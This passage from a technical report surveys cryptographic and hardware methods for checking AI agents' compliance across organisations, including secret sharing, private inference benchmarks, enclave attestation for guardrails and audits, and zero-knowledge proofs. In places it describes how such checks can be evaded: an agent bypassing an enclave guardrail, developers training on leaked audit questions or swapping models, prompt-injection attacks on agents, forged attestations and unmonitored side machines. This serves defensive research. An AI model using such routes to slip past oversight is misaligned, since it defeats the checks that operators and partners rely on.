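Money laundering is closer to a context-fragmented violation, because the suspicious pattern may run through several banks while each transfer looks normal. Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*, divided a synthetic payment network among 4 to 32 groups of banks. As the number of groups grew, F1 scores fell towards zero both for local detectors and for federated averaging that ignored payments between groups. Even with four groups, such payments made up 65% of the total.

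The most valuable remedy used payments between banks and required no extra disclosure. Both banks record such a payment, so each can partly reconstruct the other's account from its own records. With four groups, this raised F1 by a median of 0.275 over federated averaging without those payments, and most of the benefit remained with 32 groups. Banks could improve detection further by sharing two numbers per account, the total counts of its incoming and outgoing transactions. The federated detector then often matched one trained on the pooled network.

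Losavio and colleagues also let banks exchange the detector's internal summaries of each account, but this improved results only for some models and some ways of dividing the network. *Federated Layer-Wise Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection* (2026) reports better results, with this kind of exchange beating both local training and plain averaging with 3 to 15 participants. The results may differ because the banks in Losavio and colleagues' baseline already made good use of their own records.

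Companies whose agents deal with one another are in a similar position to these banks. A buyer and a supplier each have a log of their own exchange, but neither sees the other's dealings with third parties. How much they would need to share depends on the pattern they want to detect. If the pattern is many accounts paying into one, a count of the hidden payments is useful. In a separate set of synthetic tests, Losavio and colleagues found that a count raised detection quality (the area under the precision-recall curve) by 0.047. The gain was 0.042 after they added enough noise for strong privacy (ε = 0.1).

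A cycle, in which money returns to where it started by way of other banks, is harder to detect. The count barely helps, because the bank needs to know about one particular hidden payment. The internal summaries did help without noise, but even at ε = 113, where the noise gives hardly any protection, a bank did better using only its own records.

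## Can secure multiparty computation run one check over everyone's data?

When a rule depends on a total across several organisations, separate yes-or-no answers from each can't show whether it has been met. The organisations can use secure multiparty computation (MPC) to calculate the total. *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation* (Escudero, 2022) gives the example of a campaign group that wants to know whether companies in a city pay men and women equally. The group needs only averages, but the companies don't want to hand over their payrolls. A study of this kind took place in Boston.

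### Adding three private counts

Suppose companies A, B and C have agreed that their agents will send a shared customer at most ten emails a week in total. This week A's agents sent 4, B's sent 7 and C's sent 2. The companies can find the total with additive secret sharing, which the University of Toronto's *CSC310 Tutorial 12* teaches with three people who each hold a private bit. The companies do the arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of each result.

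1. Each company splits its count into three shares. It picks two of them at random between 0 and 99 and chooses the last so that all three add up to the count. A's shares are 61, 85 and 58, which add up to 204, or 4 modulo 100.
2. Each company keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each company adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the result.
4. The companies add the three announced results to get the total.

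| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Private count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 61 | 85 | 58 | 4 |
| From B | 30 | 12 | 65 | 7 |
| From C | 49 | 77 | 76 | 2 |
| Sum (modulo 100) | 40 | 74 | 99 | 13 |

The announced results are 40, 74 and 99. They add up to 213, or 13 modulo 100, so the agents sent three emails too many.

A can't learn B's count from the 30 it receives from B, because any count from 0 to 99 would fit some pair of missing shares, and all are equally likely. The announced results don't help A either, since each one mixes shares from all three companies. The total still reveals some information, as it did with the two subsidiaries' spending. If A and C shared their counts, for example, they could subtract them from the total and work out that B sent 7, and no protocol that announces the total can prevent this.

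### Why multiplying and comparing take longer

Addition requires little communication because each company adds numbers that are already on its own computer. The companies exchange messages only to hand out the shares and announce the results, and they could add up a thousand counts in the same two rounds.

Multiplication is harder than addition. Suppose two parties hold shares of two secret numbers, x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂. The product is x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂. The first party can calculate x₁y₁ and the second can calculate x₂y₂, but each of the middle terms needs a share from both. According to lecture notes from MIT, the parties can add without communicating but have to communicate for each multiplication.

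A standard solution is to prepare some random material in advance. The parties hold shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c, but nobody knows the numbers themselves. To multiply x by y, the parties reveal α = x − a and β = y − b, which disclose nothing because a and b are random. The product is then

xy = αβ + αb + βa + c.

Since α and β are now public, each party can calculate its share of the right-hand side on its own. If x = 6, y = 7, a = 10 and b = 3, then c = 30, α = −4 and β = 4, and the formula gives −16 − 12 + 40 + 30 = 42. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method takes one round of messages for each layer of multiplications. Multiplications that don't depend on one another can share a round, but one that uses another's result has to wait for it.

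Comparing numbers takes longer still, because a share doesn't show how large the secret number is. To find out whether the total is above ten without revealing it, the parties can work through its binary digits, which requires a chain of small multiplications. They also have to allow for numbers that wrap around, as when 213 became 13 in the example.

The delay depends on the network's round-trip time. Ten successive rounds take 3 milliseconds on a local network where a round trip takes 0.3 milliseconds, but 0.8 seconds on a link where it takes 80 milliseconds.

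Matching two lists also consists of comparisons. R&D and marketing could check whether an email contains any name on R&D's list of secret projects without revealing the list or the email to each other. If the email has 20 words and the list has 500 names, the simplest method makes 10,000 comparisons, though they can all run in the same rounds of communication. Like any keyword filter, the check would miss a project described in other words.

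### How many parties can collude?

A protocol's guarantees hold only up to a certain number of colluding parties. In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson showed that n parties with private channels between them can compute any function with perfect security, so even unlimited computing power would not help the colluders. This result holds if fewer than n/2 parties collude and all are semi-honest, or if fewer than n/3 collude and may be malicious. *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation* (Asharov and Lindell, 2011) gives the complete proof.

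| Parties | Most semi-honest colluders | Most malicious colluders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |

The n/2 limit comes from multiplication. In this protocol, a secret is the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree t, and each party holds another point on the curve. Any t + 1 points determine the polynomial, while t points reveal nothing about the secret. Multiplying two such polynomials gives one of degree 2t, which takes 2t + 1 points to recover, so there must be at least 2t + 1 parties. If malicious parties supply false points, the others need extra points to correct the errors.

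The limit on malicious parties rises to fewer than n/2 if the parties accept a tiny chance of failure and have a broadcast channel, which ensures that everyone receives the same message (Escudero and Fehr, *On Fully-Secure Honest Majority MPC without n2 Round Overhead*).

Two companies that don't trust each other therefore need a protocol for a dishonest majority. Such protocols rely on mathematical problems being too hard to solve in practice, and they can't stop a party from quitting before the result is shared. *The Price of Active Security in Cryptographic Protocols* (Hazay, Venkitasubramaniam and Weiss, 2020) presents protocols of this type that send only a constant factor more data than a well-known semi-honest protocol from 1987. The proportion of extra data needed to protect against cheating therefore need not keep growing as the check gets larger.

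### What does a simple joint check cost?

A sum like the one above takes two rounds of very short messages. Another way to compute it is homomorphic encryption, which lets someone calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can read. Escudero considers it too slow for many purposes but quite efficient for simple addition. On one graphics processor, Zhu and colleagues measured 0.07 milliseconds to add two encrypted blocks of numbers and 2.65 milliseconds to multiply them, about 38 times as long.

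Microsoft and its partners have measured the time and money needed for a joint check that takes much more computation. Microsoft's *EzPC*, a set of tools for writing MPC programs, can check, for example, whether a vendor's AI model is more than 70% accurate on a hospital's test images without the vendor revealing the model or the hospital revealing the images. In a trial with researchers at Stanford University and CARING, a medical imaging research centre, the team tested a 7-million-parameter model on 500 chest X-rays. Each image took 15 minutes, about 3,000 times as long as without the protection. The whole test took five days and cost under $100.

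Nearly all of that time must have gone into running the neural network, because counting the correct answers and comparing the count with 70% is a tiny calculation. Checking a limit on emails or spending should therefore take far less time. Even five days may be acceptable for an audit, since Microsoft says the legal agreements for sharing such data often take several months.

### Running a language model on hidden text

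Many policies can't be checked with a sum or a match. To decide whether "Improved login security" gives away a secret project, a checker has to understand both the email and the project. A language model could probably do this if it could read both R&D's files and marketing's draft. In principle, MPC or homomorphic encryption can run the model while hiding both texts, though usually not their length.

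The overhead is far greater. A large language model does billions of multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word). The multiplications take up most of the computing time in ordinary use, but under encryption the steps between them are the bottleneck. Softmax, for example, which turns a list of scores into proportions, needs exponentials, a division and usually a search for the largest score, so it takes many rounds of messages. The model repeats it in each of its dozens of layers.

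*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running language models and similar networks on hidden data, and finds that growth in model size has stalled. The largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. It was still 13 billion in mid-2026, by which time ordinary models had passed a trillion. Two demonstrations used larger models, but one model activates only about 2.8 billion of its 16.4 billion parameters per token, and the other, with 70 billion parameters, was only partly encrypted.

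It is also hard to tell which system is best. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of systems on eight criteria, including what each system protects, whom it protects against, and the network it runs on. Only one pair matched on all eight, and only because one team had deliberately reimplemented the other's system. Even those two teams disagree about whether to count the user's preparation time.

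The table below gives published results for one system from each of the four main types of protocol, on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Type of protocol (system) | Time per token | Traffic per token |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties with keys from a dealer (SIGMA) | 23–38 seconds | 12–19 GB |
| Secret sharing among three parties (PUMA) | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB |
| Homomorphic encryption combined with MPC (BumbleBee) | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB |
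| Homomorphic encryption alone (NEXUS) | 52 seconds, in batches of 32 | No figure |

The times don't cover the same work. SIGMA's time leaves out the preparation, in which a trusted dealer generates 255 to 419 GB of keys for each query. PUMA's is for the second token, so it doesn't include processing the prompt. NEXUS handles 32 queries at once, and a single query would take about 28 minutes.

Nobody has run larger models in these ways with full protection, so the next table contains only projections by Das and colleagues.

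| System | Time, 70 billion parameters | Traffic | Time, 405 billion parameters | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | 115 seconds | 58 GB | 384 seconds | 188 GB |
| PUMA | 27 minutes | 21 GB | 2.6 hours | 119 GB |
| BumbleBee | 2.3 hours | 18 GB | 13 hours | 43 GB |
| NEXUS, in batches of 32 | 7.6 minutes | No figure | 44 minutes | No figure |
| NEXUS, single query | 4 hours | No figure | 23 hours | No figure |

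An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token, so the protected versions would be 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. SIGMA would also need about 1.4 terabytes of keys, which take around 20 minutes to send over a fast local network.

The projections are rough. For SIGMA, a curve fitted to the smaller models predicted the time for the 13-billion-parameter model to within 7.7%, but a 70-billion-parameter model is five times as large as any model in the data. The traffic figures also depend on assumptions about growth. In these projections, PUMA's traffic rises tenfold between 7 and 70 billion parameters and BumbleBee's only about threefold, so the table is weak evidence that BumbleBee would send less data.

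A judge that reasons in writing before it decides might produce 200 tokens. At the projected speeds for a model with 70 billion parameters, generating them would take over six hours with SIGMA, not counting the keys, and almost four days with PUMA. These times might be acceptable for auditing a few important cases, but not for screening outgoing email.

### Smaller models and weaker assumptions

A small classifier is more realistic. EncFormer, a system by Zhu and colleagues, combines homomorphic encryption with MPC. It can run BERT-base, a model of about 110 million parameters that can sort short texts into categories. Processing 128 tokens takes 2.1 minutes on a local network and 8.9 minutes on a slow long-distance one. The same model takes 4.5 milliseconds without protection, so EncFormer is roughly 30,000 times slower on the local network. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.4% to 91.8%,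 on a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports a much faster result for the same model and text length, with 1.15 seconds of computing and 0.89 GB of traffic. But its system assumes that the model is public and that a dealer has already supplied 13.7 GB of single-use keys, while EncFormer keeps the model's parameters private and uses no dealer. The two teams also used different hardware. Much of the hundredfold difference may therefore come from the set-up, a problem that Das and colleagues found throughout the field.

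Most of these systems also assume that every party follows the protocol. Of the 62 in the review, 55 protect only against semi-honest parties, four protect against malicious ones, and the assumption is unclear for the other three. EncFormer and FuseFSS both assume semi-honest parties. Since companies that check one another should plan for malicious parties, most of the published overhead figures are probably too low for them.

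Private inference can also make oversight harder. Ma and colleagues point out that a company hosting a model could no longer look for abuse by reading its users' requests. They suggest limiting access and checking the model's outputs at the points where someone is meant to see them.

### Encrypting what agents send one another

AgentCrypt, by researchers at J.P. Morgan, avoids most of these costs by encrypting the messages between agents and, in its standard form, leaving the computation unencrypted. Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe three levels in *AgentCrypt*:

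- At Level 1, agents exchange readable data, which is suitable only for public information.
- At Level 2, an agent can fetch records but not read them. Every cell in the database carries a tag that states who may see it, and the tool that fetches a cell encrypts it for those people before the agent receives it.
- At Level 3, an agent can also calculate with the records. A fixed program around the agent, called the wrapper, keeps track of what the agent has read and encrypts the answer so that only someone entitled to see all of those records can open it.

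Level 2 protects against simple mistakes. If a manager asks for Aron's salary and the agent fetches Aaron's, the manager can't decrypt it. Level 3 also protects against questions that leak a fact indirectly. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's, and she asks for her own if Charlie earns more than $100,000 and for Bob's otherwise. Although she may see both salaries, which one she receives would reveal whether Charlie earns more than $100,000. Because the agent had to read Charlie's record, the wrapper encrypts the answer so that Alice can't decrypt it. This rule would also block department averages, so approved tools can apply a looser one.

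Standard Level 3 is not MPC, because the agent doing the calculation reads the data. Homomorphic encryption is an option for records that even this agent must not read, but it is slow for anything beyond simple arithmetic. Sorting 50 encrypted values took about 150 seconds on a small server.

Karthikeyan and colleagues tested the system on 914 synthetic scenarios modelled on privacy rules for areas such as health, education and finance. The agents completed the task correctly in 84% of them, and no unauthorised person could read protected data in any. The 576 scenarios that tested accidental errors, 144 for each of four kinds, raised the overall figure. In the other 338, which covered attacks and harder multi-step tasks, the average works out at about 63%. When a message had to pass through a chain of agents, it reached the right recipient only 48% of the time.

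The perfect privacy score results largely from the design, because the encryption doesn't depend on the agent behaving well, but the system does depend on the tags. When the researchers removed tags from some cells, the system refused all 120 queries that needed them. A wrong tag is more dangerous than a missing one, because the system enforces it as if it were correct.

For Titan, R&D could tag the log entry so marketing's agent would receive only unreadable text and have nothing to leak. But if the tag let marketing read the entry for internal planning, marketing's agent could still put the name in an email unless a wrapper also controlled what the agent sent out.

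In one experiment that comes closer to a check between organisations, two agents each held half the rows of every database, as two hospitals might, and a third agent questioned both. It always asked both, but the agents used the wrong database in about 6% of scenarios. The security proof allows an attacker full control of the language model but assumes that the wrapper works as intended. If each hospital ran its own wrapper, each would have to trust the other's wrapper to use the right program and tags.

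## Can a hardware enclave see the data so that no person does?

A hardware enclave can produce a signed attestation that gives each hospital evidence of which program the other is actually using as its wrapper. It can also run a large language model on both hospitals' files at close to normal speed, which MPC cannot do. The enclave is meant to prevent staff at the two hospitals and at the company operating the machine from reading the files while the model runs.

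In a hardware enclave, the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes. An attacker who controls the operating system therefore finds only encrypted text. Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents, and can run ordinary programs. Intel and AMD make processors with this feature, Amazon Web Services (AWS) has its own version called Nitro Enclaves, and some NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) can extend the protection to AI models.

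### How attestation works

Attestation relies on hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the string. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the procedure for a public program f that takes a public input x and a secret input s and produces an output r:

1. The machine loads f into the enclave and computes its hash, called the measurement, m.
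2. The program runs and produces r = f(x, s).
3. The program requests an attestation document, which contains m and a digest of the input and output, d = Hash(x, r).
4. The platform signs the document with a key that the program's owner cannot reach. A chain of certificates links this key to the company behind the platform, such as Intel or AWS.
5. The remote party checks the signature. It also hashes the published code of f and compares the result with m, then hashes x and r and compares the result with d.

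If everything matches, the remote party can conclude that an unaltered copy of f produced r from x inside a genuine enclave. It learns nothing about s except what can be inferred from r. Gloria Z adds that the remote party should send a fresh random number for the machine to include in the document, because otherwise someone could pass off an old attestation as new.

To compare hashes, the remote party has to build exactly the same program, byte for byte, from the published source code, and small differences in the build tools can change the result. Gloria Z notes that most software does not yet build identically every time. A common substitute is to trust a build service, such as GitHub Actions, to certify which source code a program came from.

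### Why rivals can send data to the same machine

A company needs an attestation before it decides whether to send its data, so one that arrives with the output is too late. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to provide one beforehand. When the enclave starts, it generates a public key and a private key, and the private key never leaves the enclave. The first attestation covers both the program and the public key. Each party checks this attestation and then encrypts its data with the public key, so only that program, in that enclave, can decrypt it.

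For Titan, the program could be a language model that compares R&D's project files with marketing's draft email and releases only "yes" or "no". Neither department would have to trust the other with its text, but both would have to inspect the program beforehand to confirm that nothing except the verdict gets out.

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* applies a similar idea to AI companies that monitor their customers' conversations for misuse. The customer and the AI company both sign a plan that states what the monitor may look for. An open-source language model in an enclave carries out the plan, and both sides must sign again to change it. The company gets safety results, and the customer can verify that nobody has secretly widened the search.

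### Proving that an agent's guardrail ran

Suppose a supplier promises a buyer that everything its agent does passes through a guardrail, a safety program that screens an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. The buyer can't confirm this, because the agent runs on the supplier's systems and the supplier regards its prompts as trade secrets. Jin and colleagues designed Proof-of-Guardrail for cases like this.

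In their system, a public wrapper program contains the guardrail and handles all the agent's messages. The machine measures the wrapper, including the guardrail and its settings, before the developer loads the private agent, which corresponds to the secret input s. Each response can come with a new attestation, which the user compares with the published wrapper. The user can therefore detect whether the developer has skipped or altered the guardrail, without ever seeing the agent's prompts.

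Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model and AWS Nitro Enclaves as the hardware. They used two existing guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks factual claims against web searches. To test whether the user could detect cheating, they altered a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the agent's response in another 100. The user's verification detected every change.

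The enclave made each step slower:

| Step | In the enclave | Ordinary machine | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Agent's response in the content-safety test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Agent's response in the factual test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |
| Producing the attestation | 98 ms | None | Not applicable |
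| Verifying it, on the user's side | 5 ms | None | Not applicable |

Jin and colleagues report an average increase of 34% in response time. Adding up the times in the table for each test, including attestation, and averaging the two increases (40.5% and 28.1%) gives the same result. Response times varied widely between requests, so the individual percentages are rough. A user who already waits over two seconds for a chatbot would probably tolerate the added delay. Most of it comes from encryption and from the proxies that carry network traffic in and out of the enclave, and little comes from attestation.

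The enclave needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 machine on which OpenClaw can otherwise run. The difference is mainly due to memory. A Nitro enclave has to hold the guardrail's whole environment in memory, including a Linux kernel, so it doesn't fit on the smallest machines. The increase is about 18 cents an hour, or roughly $130 a month for an agent that runs all the time. The ratio would be much smaller for a company whose agent already needs a large machine.

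Proof-of-Guardrail uses an enclave to prove which program handled a message while keeping the agent's design private, but Jin and colleagues assume that the developer can read the user's messages and the agent's replies. In their tests, the text also went to the outside companies that host the language models. The proof covers only the wrapper around the agent, not the agent itself, so an agent that could run its own commands inside the enclave might get around the guardrail. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues suggest allowing the developer to load only text prompts. They warn against advertising the result as proof of safety, because guardrails make mistakes and a dishonest developer can practise getting past a public one.

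### An audit in which both sides keep secrets

A safety test for AI models loses much of its value once the developer has the questions, because the developer can train a model to pass it. The developer doesn't want to give an auditor the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits so that a test can be run without the developer seeing the questions or the auditor seeing the weights.

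The auditor first agrees on the test with a regulator. The auditor and the developer then check the enclave's attestation, and each encrypts its own material for the enclave. The test runs in a sandbox inside the enclave, so that hostile code hidden in the test or the model can't interfere with the rest of the program. The enclave releases one overall score. It also produces an attestation that ties this score to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a public log. When people use the model through another enclave, they can verify that it is the one that received the score. Without this check, a company could submit a well-behaved model for the audit and deploy a different one.

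The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which don't have GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They compressed the model to fit in memory by storing each weight in 4 bits. They compared the enclave with two ordinary machines running the same compressed model, and with a GPU running the uncompressed one.

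| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on exam questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The paper's figure of 2.2 times the cost of ordinary CPU inference compares prices per token, $5.80 to $2.61, with four cores in both cases. The enclave was only about 10% slower. The rest of the price difference arises because the host needs its own cores and memory, so Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a machine twice the size to give the enclave four cores.

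The other headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, compares the ordinary four-core machine with the GPU and doesn't include the enclave. At the same prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU and runs about 110 times slower. Most of that difference comes from using a CPU for work that suits a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

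Compressing the model also limits what the audit shows. The compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on the exam questions across three runs, a spread that random sampling explains. The uncompressed model scored 58.9%, although it also ran with different settings. Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, so that auditing the compressed model can serve as an approximate audit of the original. Because their accuracy differs by about seven percentage points, a regulator might reasonably ask for an audit of the original.

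### Near-normal speed on GPUs

When a language model runs on a GPU, confidential data moves between the processor and the GPU, so the two chips have to encrypt the link between them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, points out that the GPU must also switch off its debugging and measuring tools, because these could reveal the data.

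Such protection now slows the model down very little. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it made NVIDIA's H100 GPUs process text 4–8% more slowly, and the slowdown shrank when the GPU handled more requests at once. In the same study, Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters ran entirely on Intel processors, where protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased the delay by less than 20%.

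Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at the company Confidential.ai, tested a newer generation of GPUs in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each test on one machine with the protection on and then off. With it on, a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. By comparison, the projected slowdown under cryptographic methods was at least a thousandfold.

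These low figures require careful configuration. With standard software settings, Asad and Grunseid found losses of 30–40%. The GPU calculates at its normal speed, but every command has to reach it through an encrypted channel, which raises the time per command from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a simulation that sent 181 separate commands for each step of text generation, the protection made a step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the commands into one, a step took only 4% longer. Traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid, and it accounts for the 10–13% penalty they measured when training models on eight GPUs. They didn't measure how long it takes to perform attestation or start a protected machine, or test whether the protection keeps attackers out.

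### Omega: many agents in one protected machine

Agents add overhead that tests of a single model don't measure. A task may involve several agents, some of which run only briefly, so giving each its own protected virtual machine would be wasteful. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) measured a startup time of about 18 seconds for such a machine. Their system, Omega, puts many agents into one protected virtual machine on an AMD processor, connected to a protected NVIDIA H100 GPU that runs the agents' language model.

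The agents in Omega don't need to trust one another. The design has three levels of privilege. A small monitor at the top sets the permissions, a management layer below it controls storage, communication and policy, and the agents run at the bottom, where they can't read the other levels' memory or one another's. Agents have no direct connection to the network, and the management layer checks each request to use a tool or contact another agent against a written policy. The policy can list permitted tools and recipients, restrict the values an agent may enter, limit how many times it may take an action, or require a person's approval. Omega records each decision in a tamper-evident log and returns the relevant entries with the result.

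Omega's attestation covers an agent's model, added training and policy as well as its program, because all of these affect how the agent behaves. Measuring everything for every request would take too long, since checking the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega therefore stores these measurements and, for each later request, measures only the input and output, which takes about 0.2 seconds.

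Bodea and colleagues timed agents on web tasks such as processing orders and managing accounts. Each turn (one round of the agent's work) took on average 7% longer with Omega than with ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than with containers, a lighter and less isolated way to separate programs. Omega was 5–20% faster than giving each agent its own protected virtual machine, and used about a tenth of the memory. A policy check took 40 milliseconds, compared with about 1.7 seconds for a response from the language model. The per-turn timings exclude the time for measurements.

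They also tested the policies against five kinds of planted instructions, including attempts to extract private data and to repeat a purchase. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time without a policy and never with one, though in one of the five categories this depended on a person refusing the action. The researchers wrote each policy with the attack in mind, so a company that has to anticipate unknown attacks should expect a worse result. Even when the policy blocked an attack, the agent didn't always choose the correct action. The best of three models did so for 99% of requests under normal conditions, 71% under attack, and 81% under attack with the policy switched on.

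The prototype lacks the hardware privilege levels that separate the agents from the management layer, which are an important part of the design. Bodea and colleagues estimated from a separate measurement that these would add at most 0.03% to the running time, so the speed figures are probably still about right. But the tests provide no evidence that the barrier between two companies' agents would hold.

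### Trusting the company that signs

The measurements support the main argument for enclaves, that they can run a large model on confidential text with acceptable overhead. The main argument against them is about trust. Gloria Z studied both sides during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. She examined whether enclaves could let an outsider monitor AI data centres under an international agreement without reading users' conversations.

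Every attestation depends on a signing key, and a few companies create or certify these keys. Gloria Z points out that anyone who obtained such a key, or could certify a new one, could sign a valid attestation for any program without having the chip. The checker couldn't tell this forgery from a real attestation. Customers can't easily inspect the chip either, because its design and manufacture are mostly secret. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem with enclaves.

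When an enclave runs in the cloud, its operator may be one of the parties the data needs protecting from. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the provider must guarantee that nobody has leaked the signing key and that the hardware measures programs correctly. In the two systems built on Nitro, AWS both operates the machine and vouches for the signature. An enclave there protects a company's data from its business partners, and from individual AWS employees if AWS has built it properly, but the company still has to trust AWS. That may be a small concession for two firms that already keep their records with AWS, but two governments would probably consider it a large one.

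Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts most. This makes a result harder to fake, but it puts the secret data in more places, and breaking any one enclave would be enough to expose it. Gloria Z is more hopeful about open chip designs such as OpenTitan, which outsiders can examine. Some commercial products already include such designs, though outsiders can still see little of how factories make the chips.

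### Trusting whoever has the machine

Manufacturers designed enclaves mainly to resist hostile software, such as a program run by a dishonest system administrator. Someone who can open the computer's case can attack it in other ways. RAND's guide repeats a company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", but the chip makers don't promise this.

In October 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines broke the confidentiality of current Intel and AMD enclaves. SecurityWeek reported that they also defeated the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) classes such physical attacks as out of scope. According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD also considers them out of scope and plans no fix.

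The risk of a physical attack depends on where the machine is. If two companies use an enclave in a cloud data centre that neither controls, either would need inside help to cheat, and locked cages and cameras make that harder. If a supplier runs the enclave in its own building to prove its good conduct, the party with a motive to cheat has unlimited physical access to the machine. Gloria Z's monitoring scenario is the second kind, because the country or company under inspection owns the data centre. Omega's guarantees exclude physical attacks.

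### What a valid attestation leaves open

Even with perfect hardware, the measurement may be incomplete. A program's behaviour can depend on settings it reads after it starts, and if the measurement doesn't include them, the operator can change what the program does without changing the hash. Gloria Z reports that such omissions were a major concern when the security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service, and considers them perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail. An attacker who took control of the operating system inside the enclave could also replace files after the measurement.

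A correct measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that the program enforces the right policy. Somebody has to read the code to check that. This is manageable for a short script that adds up three spending figures, but a reader can't check a language model's decisions by going through its code line by line.

An attestation also covers only what runs inside the enclave. The owner of a data centre could show valid attestations for one virtual machine and run a second, unmonitored one beside it. Gloria Z estimates that 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty on AI training, in about 100 days. On a smaller scale, a company could run one agent in an enclave for its partners to inspect and another on an ordinary server. Finding the unmonitored virtual machine or agent would take other evidence, such as records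 of a data centre's power use and network traffic, or a partner's own log of the messages it received.

Chains of agents are also difficult to verify. If a buyer's agent delegates a task to a supplier's agent, which passes part of it to a shipping company's agent, the buyer needs to know that every agent in the chain ran the expected program, that each attestation is recent, and that each message came from the agent named as its sender. Forough and colleagues list this combined attestation as an open problem. They also point out that much of the evidence on enclaves comes from single calls to a language model and carries over only partly to agents with memories, tools and partners.

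## Can an organisation prove that its agent kept a rule without showing the data?

Unlike evidence from an enclave, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require the checker to trust a chip or the company that signs for it. The organisation runs the check on its own records, using its own computers, then sends the checker a file that ordinary software can verify. The proof's security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time.

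### What makes a proof zero-knowledge

A prover makes a statement and a verifier checks it. A zero-knowledge proof has three properties:

- **Completeness.** If the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier, except with negligible probability.
- **Soundness.** If the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier, however it cheats, except with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge.** If the statement is true, the verifier learns nothing else. Formally, the verifier could have produced a record of the whole exchange alone, without the secret.

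A small example shows how the last property works. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) uses a protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. All results are remainders after division by 23. Everyone knows that 2 raised to some secret power gives 13, and the prover wants to show that it knows the power, which is 7.

1. The prover picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
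2. The verifier sends a random challenge, 5.
3. The prover calculates 3 + 5 × 7 = 38. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so it subtracts 33 and sends 5.
4. The verifier compares 2⁵ with 8 × 13⁵. Both leave a remainder of 9, so it accepts.

A prover who doesn't know the secret can prepare an answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges. Real systems use numbers with more than 70 digits, so such a prover has almost no chance of guessing the challenge. But anyone who chooses the challenge and the final answer first can work backwards to the opening message, 8, and produce the same record without knowing the secret, so the record reveals nothing about the secret. It convinced the verifier only because the prover had to send the 8 before seeing the challenge.

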